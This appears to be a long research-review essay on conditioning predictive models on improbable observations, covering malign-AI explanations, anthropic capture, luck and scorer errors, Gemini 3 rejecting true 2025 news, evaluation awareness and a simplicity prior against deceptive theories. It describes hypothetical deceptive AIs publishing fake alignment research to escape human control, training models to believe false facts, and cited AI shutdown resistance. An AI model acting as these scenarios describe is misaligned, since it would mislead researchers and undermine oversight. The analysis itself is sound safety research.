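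The claim is more plausible when restricted to requests for things beyond human ability. A superintelligence could produce these much more easily than people could, so the inequality will often hold. But the inequality guarantees only that the AI's probability rises, and a hundredfold rise from one in a billion would still leave that probability at one in ten million.

### Whether the AI would stage this observation

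The argument depends heavily on the assumption that s is close to one. As with the superconductor file, the AI must not only be able to stage an observation but also foresee the condition, have a reason to satisfy it and then do so.

Jermyn's first post suggested conditioning on a world that bans research into machine learning capabilities in the year 2000 and spends two thousand years working on alignment. A reader replied that the likeliest history behind such a strange condition was a deceptive AI that had taken over and was putting the world "through a bunch of weird dances" so that people would simulate it. More generally, the reader argued, when today's safe world gives a future very little probability, much of that future's probability may come from other pasts. Another participant asked why a deceptive AI should be more likely than people happening to do something weird. The answer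 depends on the inequality. People might have only a tiny chance of adopting such a ban, but an AI that took over would also have to choose that ban over all the others it could stage.

Lucassen and Hubinger list this foresight as an explicit assumption, with a probability of about one. In a comment under their post, Jermyn said he was struck by how much the argument depends on it. He pointed out that if the AI has to guess what people will condition on, the evidence might not favour the AI explanation at all. A user could write ten conditions that would serve her purpose equally well and choose one at random, leaving the AI at most a one in ten chance of guessing right.

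Probability theory supports part of his objection. The likelihoods of mutually exclusive conditions under any hypothesis sum to at most one. An AI therefore cannot have s near one for each of ten such conditions, and its average s across them is at most 0.1.

Lucassen answered with an example. Suppose four helpful interventions are mutually exclusive and each would happen naturally with probability one in four. If the user picks one at random, the AI also has a one in four chance of having staged it, so conditioning on it provides no evidence for the AI. But since the four interventions cover every possible outcome, the user would have got the benefit without a model. If instead each has a natural probability of one in eight, the AI's chance is still one in four, and conditioning on the chosen intervention doubles the odds of the AI. Conditioning on "one of these four happens", which has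 a natural probability of one half, would also double them.

The example generalizes to n mutually exclusive conditions that each have natural probability p. An AI that spreads its efforts evenly satisfies each with probability 1/n, so conditioning on one picked at random multiplies the odds of the AI explanation by (1/n)/p, or 1/(np). Since np is the natural probability that any of the n conditions occurs, randomizing gives the user no advantage over asking for any one of the n to occur. It does help compared with demanding one particular condition that the AI could foresee. Jermyn concluded that users should impose the least specific condition that achieves their goal. Lucassen agreed but wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomization.

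The limit on summed likelihoods does not apply to conditions that can occur together. One AI could publish a fake alignment solution, a fake superconductivity file and a fake cancer trial in the same year, with s near one for each. The most important requests may also be easy to foresee. An AI could expect people worried about AI to ask for alignment research without guessing the wording of their prompts.

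The AI also needs a motive to deceive. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* describes an AI that has taken over its own world and spends a thousand years staging research there, because it thinks people in another world may be simulating it and might copy its work into theirs. The staging takes few of its resources if it already controls everything. But perhaps only a few of the AIs that a model might assign probability to would reason this way. Hubinger and colleagues accept that many malign superintelligences would not care about fooling people who query a predictive model, but say the danger is present as long as some would and the model's predictions reflect this. The share that would not care still makes the danger smaller, because it reduces s.

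A more ordinary motive makes s larger for alignment than for most subjects. An AI that has not yet taken over might publish a fake alignment solution so that people in its own world adopt it, which would help the AI escape their control. It could have this motive without considering predictive models elsewhere. The motive doesn't apply to a superconductivity file, so a model could reasonably assign a higher probability of deception to a miraculous alignment paper than to an equally miraculous physics paper.

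These considerations lower s but don't defeat the argument. If the AI has a one in ten chance each of having a suitable motive, foreseeing the request, and acting on it, s is one in 1,000. The requested output must then be 1,000 times less probable without the AI before the AI becomes the more likely explanation. A full alignment solution next week might still be improbable enough, but a moderately good research paper might be far too probable.

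### Why a weak model can still be dangerous

The predictive model doesn't have to be superintelligent for any of this to happen. It only has to represent the possibility that a malign superintelligence could exist and might do dangerous things, which people already understand. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human alignment researcher who is trying to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. Although he has only human abilities, it would be unwise to trust his research proposals. They add that hundreds of such people could pose an existential threat.

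One reader of Jermyn's first post thought the scenario was science fiction, since no model could simulate a planet in any detail for thousands of years. Someone explained in reply that "simulation" meant only that the model predicts observations as if it had run one, and that a rough picture of how people think and a few facts about the physical world would be enough for this. Similarly, a model can write a misleading paper as a deceptive AI would without working out every step by which that imagined AI came to power.

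The model's limits restrict how bad the text can be, because it can't fill a paper with tricks it has no way of computing. For most of their discussion, Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless assume that looking at an output predicted from a malign superintelligence is always fatal, and Lucassen and Hubinger assume the same. This is a reasonable worst case for planning, but it is too strong for weak models, whose deliberate errors a competent reviewer might well find. She is less likely to find them if she has asked for research beyond her own ability. Even a deceiver of modest ability could then do harm by including one plausible flaw in a method that people go on to use to build a more powerful system.

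### Simulated worlds

*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a variant called anthropic capture, in which the model infers that its training data came from a simulation. Whoever runs a simulation can change it at will, so a future malign AI that ran many simulations of the predictor's surroundings could make the predictor expect almost anything. The model might give this a high probability from the start, or an improbable condition might raise it. For example, a user might condition on a true random number generator producing one particular number out of a million. An AI confined to the physical world could not arrange that unless it had tampered with the device, but whoever runs a simulation can simply choose the number. Conditioning on that number can therefore raise the odds of a simulation by a factor of up to a million. The probability of being in a simulation thus sets another lower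 limit on how unlikely a condition can safely be. Asking about an earlier date can lower the limit set by a malign AI on Earth, but it does not lower this one. The risk also depends on how the model represents its "camera", the process that produces its data. If it considers only the physical process that collected the data, it has no reason to predict what simulated cameras would show. If it searches over every process that could have generated such data, its candidates include simulations. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that better conditions or basic training techniques will solve this, and think that confidence in a solution would probably require tools for inspecting the model's internal workings.

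### Safe only where people were safe already

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that predictions of the future are likely to be safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in that future, but dangerous if such AIs are likely, which is when people would most need the help. Without a way around this problem, conditioning predictive models would not reduce the overall risk from AI. They present this as a reason to look for events to condition on that make malign AIs less likely, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories.

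The conclusion understates the risk of rare requests, because safety depends on the model's beliefs and the rarity of the request as well as on the actual state of AI. Even in a safe world, a model may assign a probability of one in a million to a malign AI. If people would satisfy a request only once in a billion tries, the AI could still be the leading explanation. A model that overestimates the danger would also produce deceptive text in a safe world.

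In another respect it is too pessimistic. Lucassen and Hubinger compare two ways of using a plan that would succeed with probability c. People can carry it out, or they can condition a model on its success and copy the resulting research. Let n be the probability the model gives to a world without a manipulative AI, before any condition. If the AI would always stage the success, the chance that the copied research comes from a world without one is

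n·c / (n·c + 1 − n)

This exceeds c when n is greater than 1/(2 − c), which is a little over one half for a plan that would almost certainly fail. With n = 0.9 and c = 0.01, carrying out the plan succeeds 1% of the time, while copying research from the predicted world succeeds about 8% of the time. The other 92% of predictions come from worlds with a manipulative AI. With these values, using the model improves people's chances even though deception is by far the most likely explanation.

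The comparison assumes that research from a world without the AI is sound and that people can copy it successfully. It also counts only the chance of success, so it treats a failed plan and a catastrophe the same. Someone who could wait, or try a different plan later, would have good reason to refuse a 92% chance of receiving text from a manipulative AI. Lucassen and Hubinger say that using a condition anywhere near their limit would require extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts. Still, their calculation shows that conditioning could help when people are likely to fail at alignment but the model assigns a low probability to a malign AI already existing.

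The argument has had little public testing. *The Case for Predictive Models*, a post written just over a year after the paper, says that reactions were mostly positive but discussion was minimal, and that the ideas largely failed to gain traction, partly because of the paper's size. One commenter on the post still regarded a purely predictive AI that predicts a deceptive one as "a huge and important problem", provided that future systems continue to look very much like present ones. The arithmetic does not address that condition. Hubinger and colleagues accept that fine-tuning may produce a model that is no longer well described as predictive, and that their ways of keeping it safe would then no longer apply.

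## What trained models infer from success and surprise

A trained system is conditioned on something improbable whenever someone asks it for an unusually high score or shows it news that looks impossible. The arithmetic of conditioning limits how far this can move a learned prior, but which explanation becomes more likely depends on what the system has learned. The simplest systems never put the explanation into words. For example, a program that imitates winning games plays as though it will keep being lucky. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can see which explanations come up, although that reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

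Six explanations recur in the experiments and episodes below.

| Explanation | What it means | What would tell it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | Chance turned an ordinary or bad choice into a good result | The result gets worse, on average, when someone repeats the choice |
| Scorer error | The instrument that judges the result gives a high score to something poor | A direct measurement, or a scorer with different training data, disagrees |
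| Fiction | Someone wrote a story, satire or hypothetical without expecting readers to take it as fact | The place of publication, or the writer's own account of the text |
| Test | Someone built the situation to see how the model would respond | The same request never turns up in ordinary use, or the model's actions affect nothing outside the exercise |
| Forgery | Someone made the observation so that others would believe it | A source outside the suspected forger's control contradicts it |
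| AI author | An AI wrote the text, honestly or otherwise | Records of who wrote it, or features that AI text has and human text lacks |

These explanations can overlap, since a test may contain forged documents and an AI may write fiction. A test that hides its purpose is also a form of deception, because the evaluators stage it to mislead the model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds some stranger candidates. A model might take a video with small violations of physics for a scene from an animated film. It might also recognise a text as its own earlier output, since a model receives each word it produces as input before producing the next. Any continuation would then count as a correct prediction, because the text continues with whatever the model writes.

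### Luck

A Decision Transformer is a network that learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action, given the current situation and the total reward still to come, called the return. To get good performance, the user supplies a high return, and the network outputs the actions that usually came before returns that high. Conditioning on success in this way works well when the same actions always have the same results.

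Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a small gamble to show what happens when they don't. A player has three actions. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third is a worse gamble. The training data come from a player who chooses each action a third of the time. Suppose the user now asks for a return of 1. The safe action produces that return every time and the second action produces it half the time, so two-thirds of the matching episodes contain the safe action and one-third contain the gamble. A policy that imitates those episodes will gamble a third of the time, and its average return is

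−2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 ≈ −0.17

The safe action alone would have earned 1. More data can't fix this, because one-third is the correct posterior probability that the player gambled. The posterior describes what the player probably did, not what someone should do next. The gamble always wins in the episodes that pass the filter, so a policy that copies them is built on the assumption that gambling guarantees a win.

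If a gamble sometimes returns more than 1, asking for a higher return makes things worse, because conditioning on a return above 1 rules out the safe action and leaves only gambles.

Paster and colleagues tested this on the gamble and on two harder games, where the best possible average return is also 1. In Connect Four, the opponent fails to place a piece in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some of the training data come from a policy that always plays in that column. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the player earns 1 for making a tile worth 128 and nothing otherwise. The researchers compared their method, ESPER, with a Decision Transformer and conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action cautiously. The table gives the best average return each method reached.

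| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper is inconsistent about Connect Four. Its text gives the Decision Transformer an average of no more than 0.2, a 60% win rate. The Decision Transformer does worse than ESPER on either figure. In one comparison, increasing the data from 5% to all five million steps did not improve the return-conditioned policy.

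ESPER groups episodes so that knowing an episode's group does not help predict the environment's chance events. It then conditions on the group's average return instead of the single episode's return. Paster and colleagues prove that imitation can reliably reach a goal only if conditioning on that goal does not change the probabilities of the environment's chance events. This gives a precise test for luck. If the chance events are distributed differently in the successful episodes than in the full data, some of the success came from luck.

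*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a similar result, a 2022 proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that return conditioning finds the best policy only when the environment is nearly deterministic, the data include expert play, and each return corresponds to one best action.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) is more favourable to the method. It proves that exactly imitating the successful episodes never lowers the success rate, provided "success" is a yes-or-no outcome that matches what the user wants. When the method fails, it is usually because imitation hardly changes anything. With two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitating the wins of a player who picks at random raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. Even in Paster's gamble, the imitator does better than the random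 player it copied, who averages below −1.

Conditioning on success can again favour worse choices when users define success as passing a very high threshold. Russo's example has 100 slot machines that pay between 0 and 1. One reliably pays close to 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but tend to pay either almost nothing or almost everything. At a moderately high threshold of 0.9, the reliable machine does better, passing about 58% of the time compared with about 20% for a typical erratic one. At an extreme threshold of 0.999, it passes only about once in 5,900 tries, while the erratic machine passes about once in 50. An erratic machine is therefore about 120 times as likely as the reliable one to satisfy a user who demands 0.999, even though it is a much worse choice.

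Adding a word to a document has a deterministic result, so generating text involves no luck of this kind. Russo notes that in deterministic settings, imitating successful episodes reproduces them faithfully. But luck matters again when the text describes uncertain events. If a user conditions a predictive model on a world in which an alignment plan worked and then copies the plan, she may get a mediocre plan that happened to work. Lucassen and Hubinger's comparison assumed that copied research is sound, and luck is a reason to doubt this even in worlds without a deceptive AI.

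### Errors in the scorer

Repeating a choice can show whether its success was luck, but it can't reveal a mistake that the scorer makes every time. Scientists who design proteins by computer often have to rely on a scorer with this flaw. They train a model to predict a property, such as how brightly a protein glows, and then search for sequences with extreme predicted values. This is an observation conditional, with the predictor as the camera, because they condition on the predicted brightness rather than the actual brightness.

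Suppose one sequence in a million glows brightly enough to meet a threshold, and the predictor wrongly passes one dull sequence in 10,000. About 99% of the sequences that pass will be dull. A stricter threshold raises that share if the number of truly bright sequences falls faster than the number of errors.

In *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019) demonstrated the problem with an invented property that depends on a single number. They trained a small neural network on noisy measurements from half of that number's range. Beyond the data, the network's predictions kept rising while the true value fell to zero, so a search for the highest prediction would end up where the network was most wrong.

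Their remedy was to fit a generative model to the known examples and use it as a prior, conditioned on a design's property being high enough according to the predictor. Such designs are usually far too rare to find by sampling, so the method starts with an easier threshold and raises it in steps. At each step it refits a search model to promising samples, giving less weight to those that are unlikely under the original prior so that the search doesn't drift away from it. In the one-dimensional example, the most probable design had a higher true value than the design the predictor scored highest.

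Brookes and colleagues then ran a larger simulation based on measurements of real fluorescent proteins. They fitted a statistical model to the measurements and treated its values as the truth so that they could check new designs. They trained the predictors on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of the data and compared eight design methods. The methods without a prior found sequences with high predicted brightness but low true brightness. Conditioning the prior produced the brightest designs.

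The prior therefore protected against the predictor's errors here, much as the base distribution protects a quantilizer. This worked because the predictor's worst errors were on sequences to which the prior assigned low probability. The prior would not protect against errors on ordinary-looking sequences, and a demanding enough condition can outweigh any fixed penalty for unusual ones. The experiment also used 2019 models and a simulated ground truth, so it explains the mechanism but doesn't show how often that mechanism spoils designs in laboratories today.

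### True news that looks forged

A language model without outside access can only compare what a user shows it with what it has learned, because it can't repeat an experiment or measure a protein. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3 and told it that the year was 2025, which it would not accept. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, he showed it news articles and images from 2025, and it answered that they were fabricated and accused him of using synthetic content. Karpathy wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it".

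Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* attributes the mistake to training data that ended in 2024 and the lack of an internet connection. Once the model could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes its reaction: "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now." Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that other users then described similar arguments with language models, some about who held political office.

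Karpathy's extra articles, like the physicist's extra replication reports, did little to rule out a trick. The search results, which came from a source he did not control, settled the matter. The model seems to have started with a mistaken belief about the date, and only that belief made 2025 improbable. Companies release models months after the training data end, and people go on using them for much longer, so a well-calibrated prior would put most of its probability on dates after the last training document.

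Models can also be wrong about when their training data end. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated models' cutoffs by asking them about events from different periods. Grok-4 answered well on events up to late 2024, which matches the November 2024 cutoff stated by its developer, but when asked directly it gave November 2023. A model with that belief could mistake events from the last year of its training data for future events.

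The Karpathy conversation is one anecdote, but other users have found similar reasoning in Gemini 3. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from early 2026, collects excerpts from the model's visible reasoning about ordinary questions. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model searched, found accurate reports from 2026, and reasoned that they suggested an "alternate reality or satire". It described real language models released after its training as speculative. Asked about the US vice president hosting a talk show, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that it was probably being tested. When it encountered the most surprising events of 2026, it considered whether the system clock was wrong, whether it was being asked for predictions, and whether it was a future model with future data.

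These excerpts make the search results in Karpathy's case look less decisive, because the model treated search results as suspect too. It still nearly always reached a reasonable answer, often by treating the present as a hypothetical and answering within it, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the model has accepted the news. One reader suggested that the suspicion is a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that a model reads. These attacks often try to convince a model that its situation is very odd, so a model trained to resist them might also doubt reports that are odd but true.

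Video fact-checking provides clearer cases of a model rejecting real events because they are unlikely. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a language model that classified videos by their content. It labelled a genuine construction accident as fake on the grounds that a worker's impalement on a steel bar was "highly improbable". For another video, it treated 29 February 2024, a leap day, as a nonexistent date.

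A second model in the same work searched for reports and tended to treat a lack of them as proof that nothing had happened. A lack of reports lowers the probability of an event only to the extent that a real event would have produced some. The model's reasoning is sound for one video in the collection, which claimed that an asteroid had hit the Moon, because news organisations everywhere would have covered it. The reasoning is much weaker for an accident on one building site, which might leave no trace online.

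Larger studies confirm that models do badly on recent news but give less evidence about why. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's fact-checking accuracy was 70.07% on claims from before 2024 and 48.74% on later ones. *TiEBe* (2025) found that accuracy fell for events from 2023 to 2025 and that most models refused more questions about them. Neither result shows how often a model rejects true news as forged. Accuracy could also fall because a model accepts false claims, and a model may refuse a question only because it lacks the information to answer.

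In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged false claims about events after its training and named the basis for each judgement. Among the 240 false claims in the final set, it named general knowledge for 122, no reliable basis for 108, resemblance to a known conspiracy theory for nine, and a remembered fact for one. These are the model's own reports and may not describe how it reached its verdicts. Rejecting a false claim on general knowledge is reasonable, but a model that does this would also reject a true report of a sufficiently surprising event.

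### Going along with a prompt

A model can also accept a surprising statement for the length of a conversation without treating it as true. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts inside a special tag in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked questions whose answers depended on them. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. When it used a fact, it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt.

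The model explains the improbable statement by inferring only that somebody put it in the prompt, which is certainly true. It draws no conclusion about whether the rest of the world fits the statement, because the user has supplied only an observation conditional, which conditions the model on seeing the statement and not on its being true.

Training can change this. Sutradhar and Roger generated about 10,000 false facts and, for each one, hundreds of articles and textbook passages that treated it as true. They trained the model to predict these documents with the matching fact in the tag. On facts it had never seen, the belief rate rose to 65% with 100 training facts and to 86% with 10,000. The model also began to invent supporting details and to dismiss the true account as outdated.

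The effect was weaker for facts about events after the model's training data ended. The model still tended to attribute these facts to the context, even though nothing it had learned about the events contradicted them. It also abandoned its new beliefs more easily when a user challenged them than it did beliefs trained in one at a time.

To look beyond the wording of the answers, the researchers used a technique that translates a network's intermediate activity into words. When the original model processed a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often than usual. In the trained model, these words were about as rare as for true facts. This suggests that the training changed more than the phrasing, although counting words does not directly measure belief. All the models had seven or eight billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

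### Suspecting a test

Some improbable requests are tests. Suppose one conversation in 100 is a test, and a particular emergency is 1,000 times as common in tests as in real use. A model that encounters that emergency should then assign a probability of about 91% to being in a test.

The UK AI Security Institute faces this problem when it tests whether models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. A model with accurate expectations about how people use it could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the environment. To separate the effect of the task from that of the environment, the institute ran its sabotage scenarios and real tasks from its staff's use of a coding assistant in the same simulated environments.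 If a model suspects a test more often in the sabotage scenarios, the difference must come from the tasks.

If that reasoning is right, improbable scenarios should raise suspicion, and Gemini 3's comments on surprising news fit this prediction. But besides being less probable than an ordinary task, a high-stakes task may contain an obvious temptation or resemble a published benchmark (a standard set of test questions). To show that improbability itself matters, researchers would need to compare scenarios that differ only in how likely they are.

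Researchers usually measure this suspicion by counting how often a model mentions a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how Bharadwaj and Kirk tracked this rate through the training of the open model OLMo-3. The rate was negligible throughout pre-training and rose substantially when the model learned from example answers. Training on people's preferences between answers lowered it, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions raised it again. Aranguri and Bloom found that extending only this last stage roughly doubled the rate.

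These results suggest that later training shapes the test explanation more than pre-training does, which matters for an argument about what a pre-trained predictor would infer. They don't prove this, because a pre-trained model has little reason to comment on its own situation and might give a high probability to a test without mentioning one.

Reading many tests during training could also give a model some reason to expect another. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model often thought it was being evaluated while it helped edit a newsletter. It treated the newsletter's accurate account of 2025 as fiction and did not believe that GPT-5 was real. The model could also reproduce an identifying string that the creators of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, put in their files so that developers could exclude them from training data. This indicates that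 Google probably trained on a lot of benchmark material, though the post does not show that this caused the model's suspicion.

Common rules for scoring whether a model suspects a test also give points for suspecting fiction. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a rule from the auditing tool Petri that scores awareness out of 10. A model gets 10 if it states, with reasons and without being told, that it is in a safety test, and at least 7 if it states that it is taking part in role play or fiction. An average of 7 could therefore come from a model that usually suspects fiction or from one that suspects a test in most conversations. The rule also counts a suspicion that appears in only one branch of a conversation, because the model may have had the same suspicion in the other branches without stating it.

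Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements of this awareness into models' reasoning and found only limited effects on benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on the FORTRESS safety benchmark. In other work, fine-tuning on documents that describe how evaluations work made models behave more safely in tests without mentioning the tests. Counting the remarks in which a model suspects a test can therefore miss part of what it has inferred. This also matters for guardrails if suspecting a test lowers a model's estimate of harm.

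### Fiction and AI authors

The direct tests of whether a language model infers that a text is fiction or was written by an AI are old and small. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reported them in 2023, using OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 generation. In one test, text-davinci-002 judged whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often accepted an article with an earlier date but rejected the same article when it was dated after 2022, even when the text contained no obvious clue to the year.

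This is roughly what would happen if the model treated text from the future as fiction. But the same article might fail with the date 2050 and pass with 2100. The model also accepted an article about success in the US midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when there are no midterms, and one about snow in New York dated July. It evidently did not reliably match dates to events. Hubinger and colleagues say they only "weakly believe" that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. Their paper originally included an example of a prompt improved by a future date, but they removed it after further checks left them unsure that the effect was real.

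Their best guess was that such models, when given a future date, write what a person today would write under that date instead of predicting the future. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the actual present even when told otherwise. A user who asks such a model for alignment research from 2050 will probably get a present-day imitation, which is useless to her but contains no prediction of a future AI.

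The test of AI authorship used an essay titled "The future of AI" that text-davinci-002 had written. When the words "This article was written by" followed the essay, the model continued with "an AI writer". When they came directly after the title, the continuation was "Sophia". The model may have inferred from the essay's style that an AI wrote it. However, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, which could have made it more likely to call itself an AI. AI-written articles may also be more likely to end with a statement of authorship. "Sophia" is ambiguous because it is also the name of a well-known humanoid robot. The result was reproducible on the same day but not later, even at a setting that should always give the same output, which suggests that the model offered under that name had changed.

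Whatever the cause, the answer was right, because an AI had written the essay. The test is a small example of a model inferring from a text that its author was an AI. Nothing in it suggests that the model imagined a hostile author or changed its own writing to suit one.

None of these experiments or episodes shows a model inferring that a malign superintelligence produced an observation and then writing what that superintelligence would write. When language models did infer staging, they suspected a user playing a trick, an evaluator, or a writer of satire. These explanations have an advantage over a superintelligence because such people are common and because someone who sets out to write a test or a story about an event will almost certainly produce the observation. In the earlier example, a baseline probability of one in 1,000 and a one in 100 chance of staging gave the malign AI a weight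 of 10⁻⁵. Tests and stories together have the same weight if a model expects one text in 100 to be a test or a story, and one in 1,000 of those to announce a full alignment solution.

The comparison could change in stronger models, especially if users add conditions that rule out jokes, stories and tests. The evidence also comes mostly from assistants trained extensively after pre-training, whereas the argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models* concerns a model that only predicts. To test that argument directly, researchers could give a purely pre-trained model a series of announcements, each harder for people to produce than the last, and ask it who wrote each one. They would then need to check whether the continuations contain more hidden errors as the inferred author changes from a person to an AI.

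## Whether a preference for simple theories keeps deceptive ones out

A Scientist AI scores theories before it answers, using a prior that gives longer theories less probability. Bengio and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that this makes theories with hidden goals unlikely. A theory in their design is a set of causal mechanisms, each with only a few direct causes. Adding an agent with goals takes extra instructions, and ten extra bits cut the theory's prior by a factor of 1,024. Bengio and colleagues expect an elaborate agent to need many more than ten.

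They also expect the additions to make the theory's predictions worse. A neural network has to approximate the calculations with limited computation, so any computation used to plan a takeover reduces accuracy elsewhere. An agentic theory would then lose probability for both its length and its poorer fit. They call this a "double penalty" and add that the threat needs more research.

The penalty for poor fit can be far larger than the penalty for length. A theory that gives each of 10,000 observations 1% less probability than its rival incurs about 145 bits more penalty for fit. But a deceptive theory can match its honest rival on all the training data and differ only in situations the data never covered. Such a theory is penalized only for its extra length.

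### The break-even rule

An observation with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one in a million can offset about 20 bits of description length. Suppose that a deceptive theory D is b bits longer than an ordinary theory O, and that both have fitted everything so far equally well. After an observation E, the odds of D against O are

P(D | E) / P(O | E) = 2^(a − b), where a = log₂( P(E | D) / P(E | O) )

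D becomes more probable than O when a is greater than b, that is, when D reduces the surprise of the observation by more bits than it adds in length. The table gives the posterior probability of D, assuming that E has a probability of one in a million under O and that D and O are the only theories.

| Extra length of D | D makes E certain | D gives E a 1 in 100 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 99.9% | 91% |
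| 20 bits | 49% | 0.9% |
| 30 bits | 0.09% | 0.001% |

A 10-bit penalty therefore gives little protection when conditioning on a one-in-a-million observation if the deceptive theory predicts that observation well. A 30-bit penalty is enough even if the theory predicts it perfectly, because the amplification ceiling limits the gain to 20 bits.

The penalty for a theory's length applies only once, while surprise adds up across observations. Two unrelated observations that each have a probability of one in a million under O add up to 40 bits of surprise, enough to overcome the 30-bit penalty. The number of deceptive theories also matters. If 1,024 of them are each 30 bits longer than O, together they have as much prior probability as a single theory 20 bits longer.

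Ordinary theories can also be extended to fit a surprising observation. If a new physical mechanism adds 15 bits to an ordinary theory and makes the superconductor file almost certain, a deceptive theory with a 20-bit penalty is still 32 times less probable. This helps only if the system finds the mechanism. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that only trying every theory can guarantee finding all the good ones. They suggest supplying every existing scientific theory as a candidate, but the mechanism behind a real discovery may not be among them.

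The ten-bit figure only illustrates how the penalty grows. Nobody has measured how many bits a hidden agenda would add to a theory in a working Scientist AI, and the number depends on the language the system writes its theories in.

### Deceivers in the world and theories with an agenda

"Deceptive theory" can mean a theory in which somebody is deceiving people, as in the AI-staged superconductor file, or a theory whose own predictions serve an agenda, whatever world it describes. The 2025 argument concerns theories with an agenda and gives much less protection against theories about deceivers.

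A theory must include deceivers to explain ordinary data, which describe fraud, propaganda and espionage, and now deception by AI systems too. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues cites mounting evidence of deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in AI systems, including a 2026 finding that they can resist shutdown when their objectives are incomplete. Once a theory includes such behaviour, it needs few further instructions to allow for one more forger. That leaves the probability that somebody forged this particular file, given in the superconductor table as one in a million for an AI, or about 20 bits. A stronger preference for short theories would barely change that probability.

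Designers should not want to remove these theories anyway. A system that could not consider fraud would have accepted Ranga Dias's superconductivity data as genuine. If the physicist's file is probably a forgery, a Scientist AI should report that.

An agenda-bearing theory is a different problem because it can give false answers that serve some purpose even if nobody in the world it describes is lying. For example, a theory could predict every laboratory measurement as well as standard physics does, but give a high probability to the false claim "this material is safe to manufacture". If that theory had most of the posterior probability, it would largely determine the answer, because the system averages over theories. The physicist would then receive the falsehood as the system's own estimate.

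Rare observations raise the probability of agenda-bearing theories less than that of theories about deceivers. A forger makes the superconductor file likely. But if a theory's predictions become misleading only after such a file is observed, the theory gave the file the same probability as its honest rival did, so a equals zero and the odds between them do not change. An agenda-bearing theory gains from a rare condition only if it predicted the condition better than honest theories did. It can still do harm with the probability it already has, which depends on how much length its agenda adds.

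### The malign universal prior

Bengio and colleagues cite a 2016 argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, which suggests that an agenda may not make a theory any longer. The argument concerns the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which covers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. A program's running time does not affect its weight. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, so it serves as an ideal of open-minded prediction.

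Mark Xu restates the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A very short program can specify a whole universe with simple laws.
2. If the program runs for long enough, intelligent beings with goals may evolve in that universe.
3. The beings may discover that their laws are simple. They can then infer that their universe has some weight in the universal prior, and that whatever the program reads out of their universe counts as a prediction.
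4. They look for other worlds in which someone uses this prior to make important decisions, and they arrange for their own universe's output to match the data from those worlds. Accurate predictions raise their program's posterior probability.
5. When an important decision arrives, they change the output to influence it.

The program specifies some laws, a starting state and a rule for reading the output. It contains no instruction to deceive, and the agenda develops as the program runs. Xu uses this to answer the objection that a predictor that turns malign must be more complicated than one that never does. The objection assumes that somebody has to write the change of behaviour into the program, and the 10-bit argument makes the same assumption about agentic instructions.

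Xu estimates the length of such a program from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules. Programmers have written it in as few as six bytes in some languages. He adds eight bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and two for the output rule, for a total of 16. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The eight bytes are a guess, since nobody knows of a pattern in the Game of Life that produces intelligence.

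Even 16 bytes is 128 bits, but an honest theory also needs bits to specify our physics and to pick out the particular instrument or archive in the universe that produced the data. The beings can avoid using some of those bits by concentrating on worlds where the prior guides decisions. Xu supposes that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the beings, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. If the beings ignore everything else, they gain 30 to 40 bits over a theory that treats every place in its universe alike. The argument depends on whether this gain is larger than the number of bits needed to specify the beings' universe.

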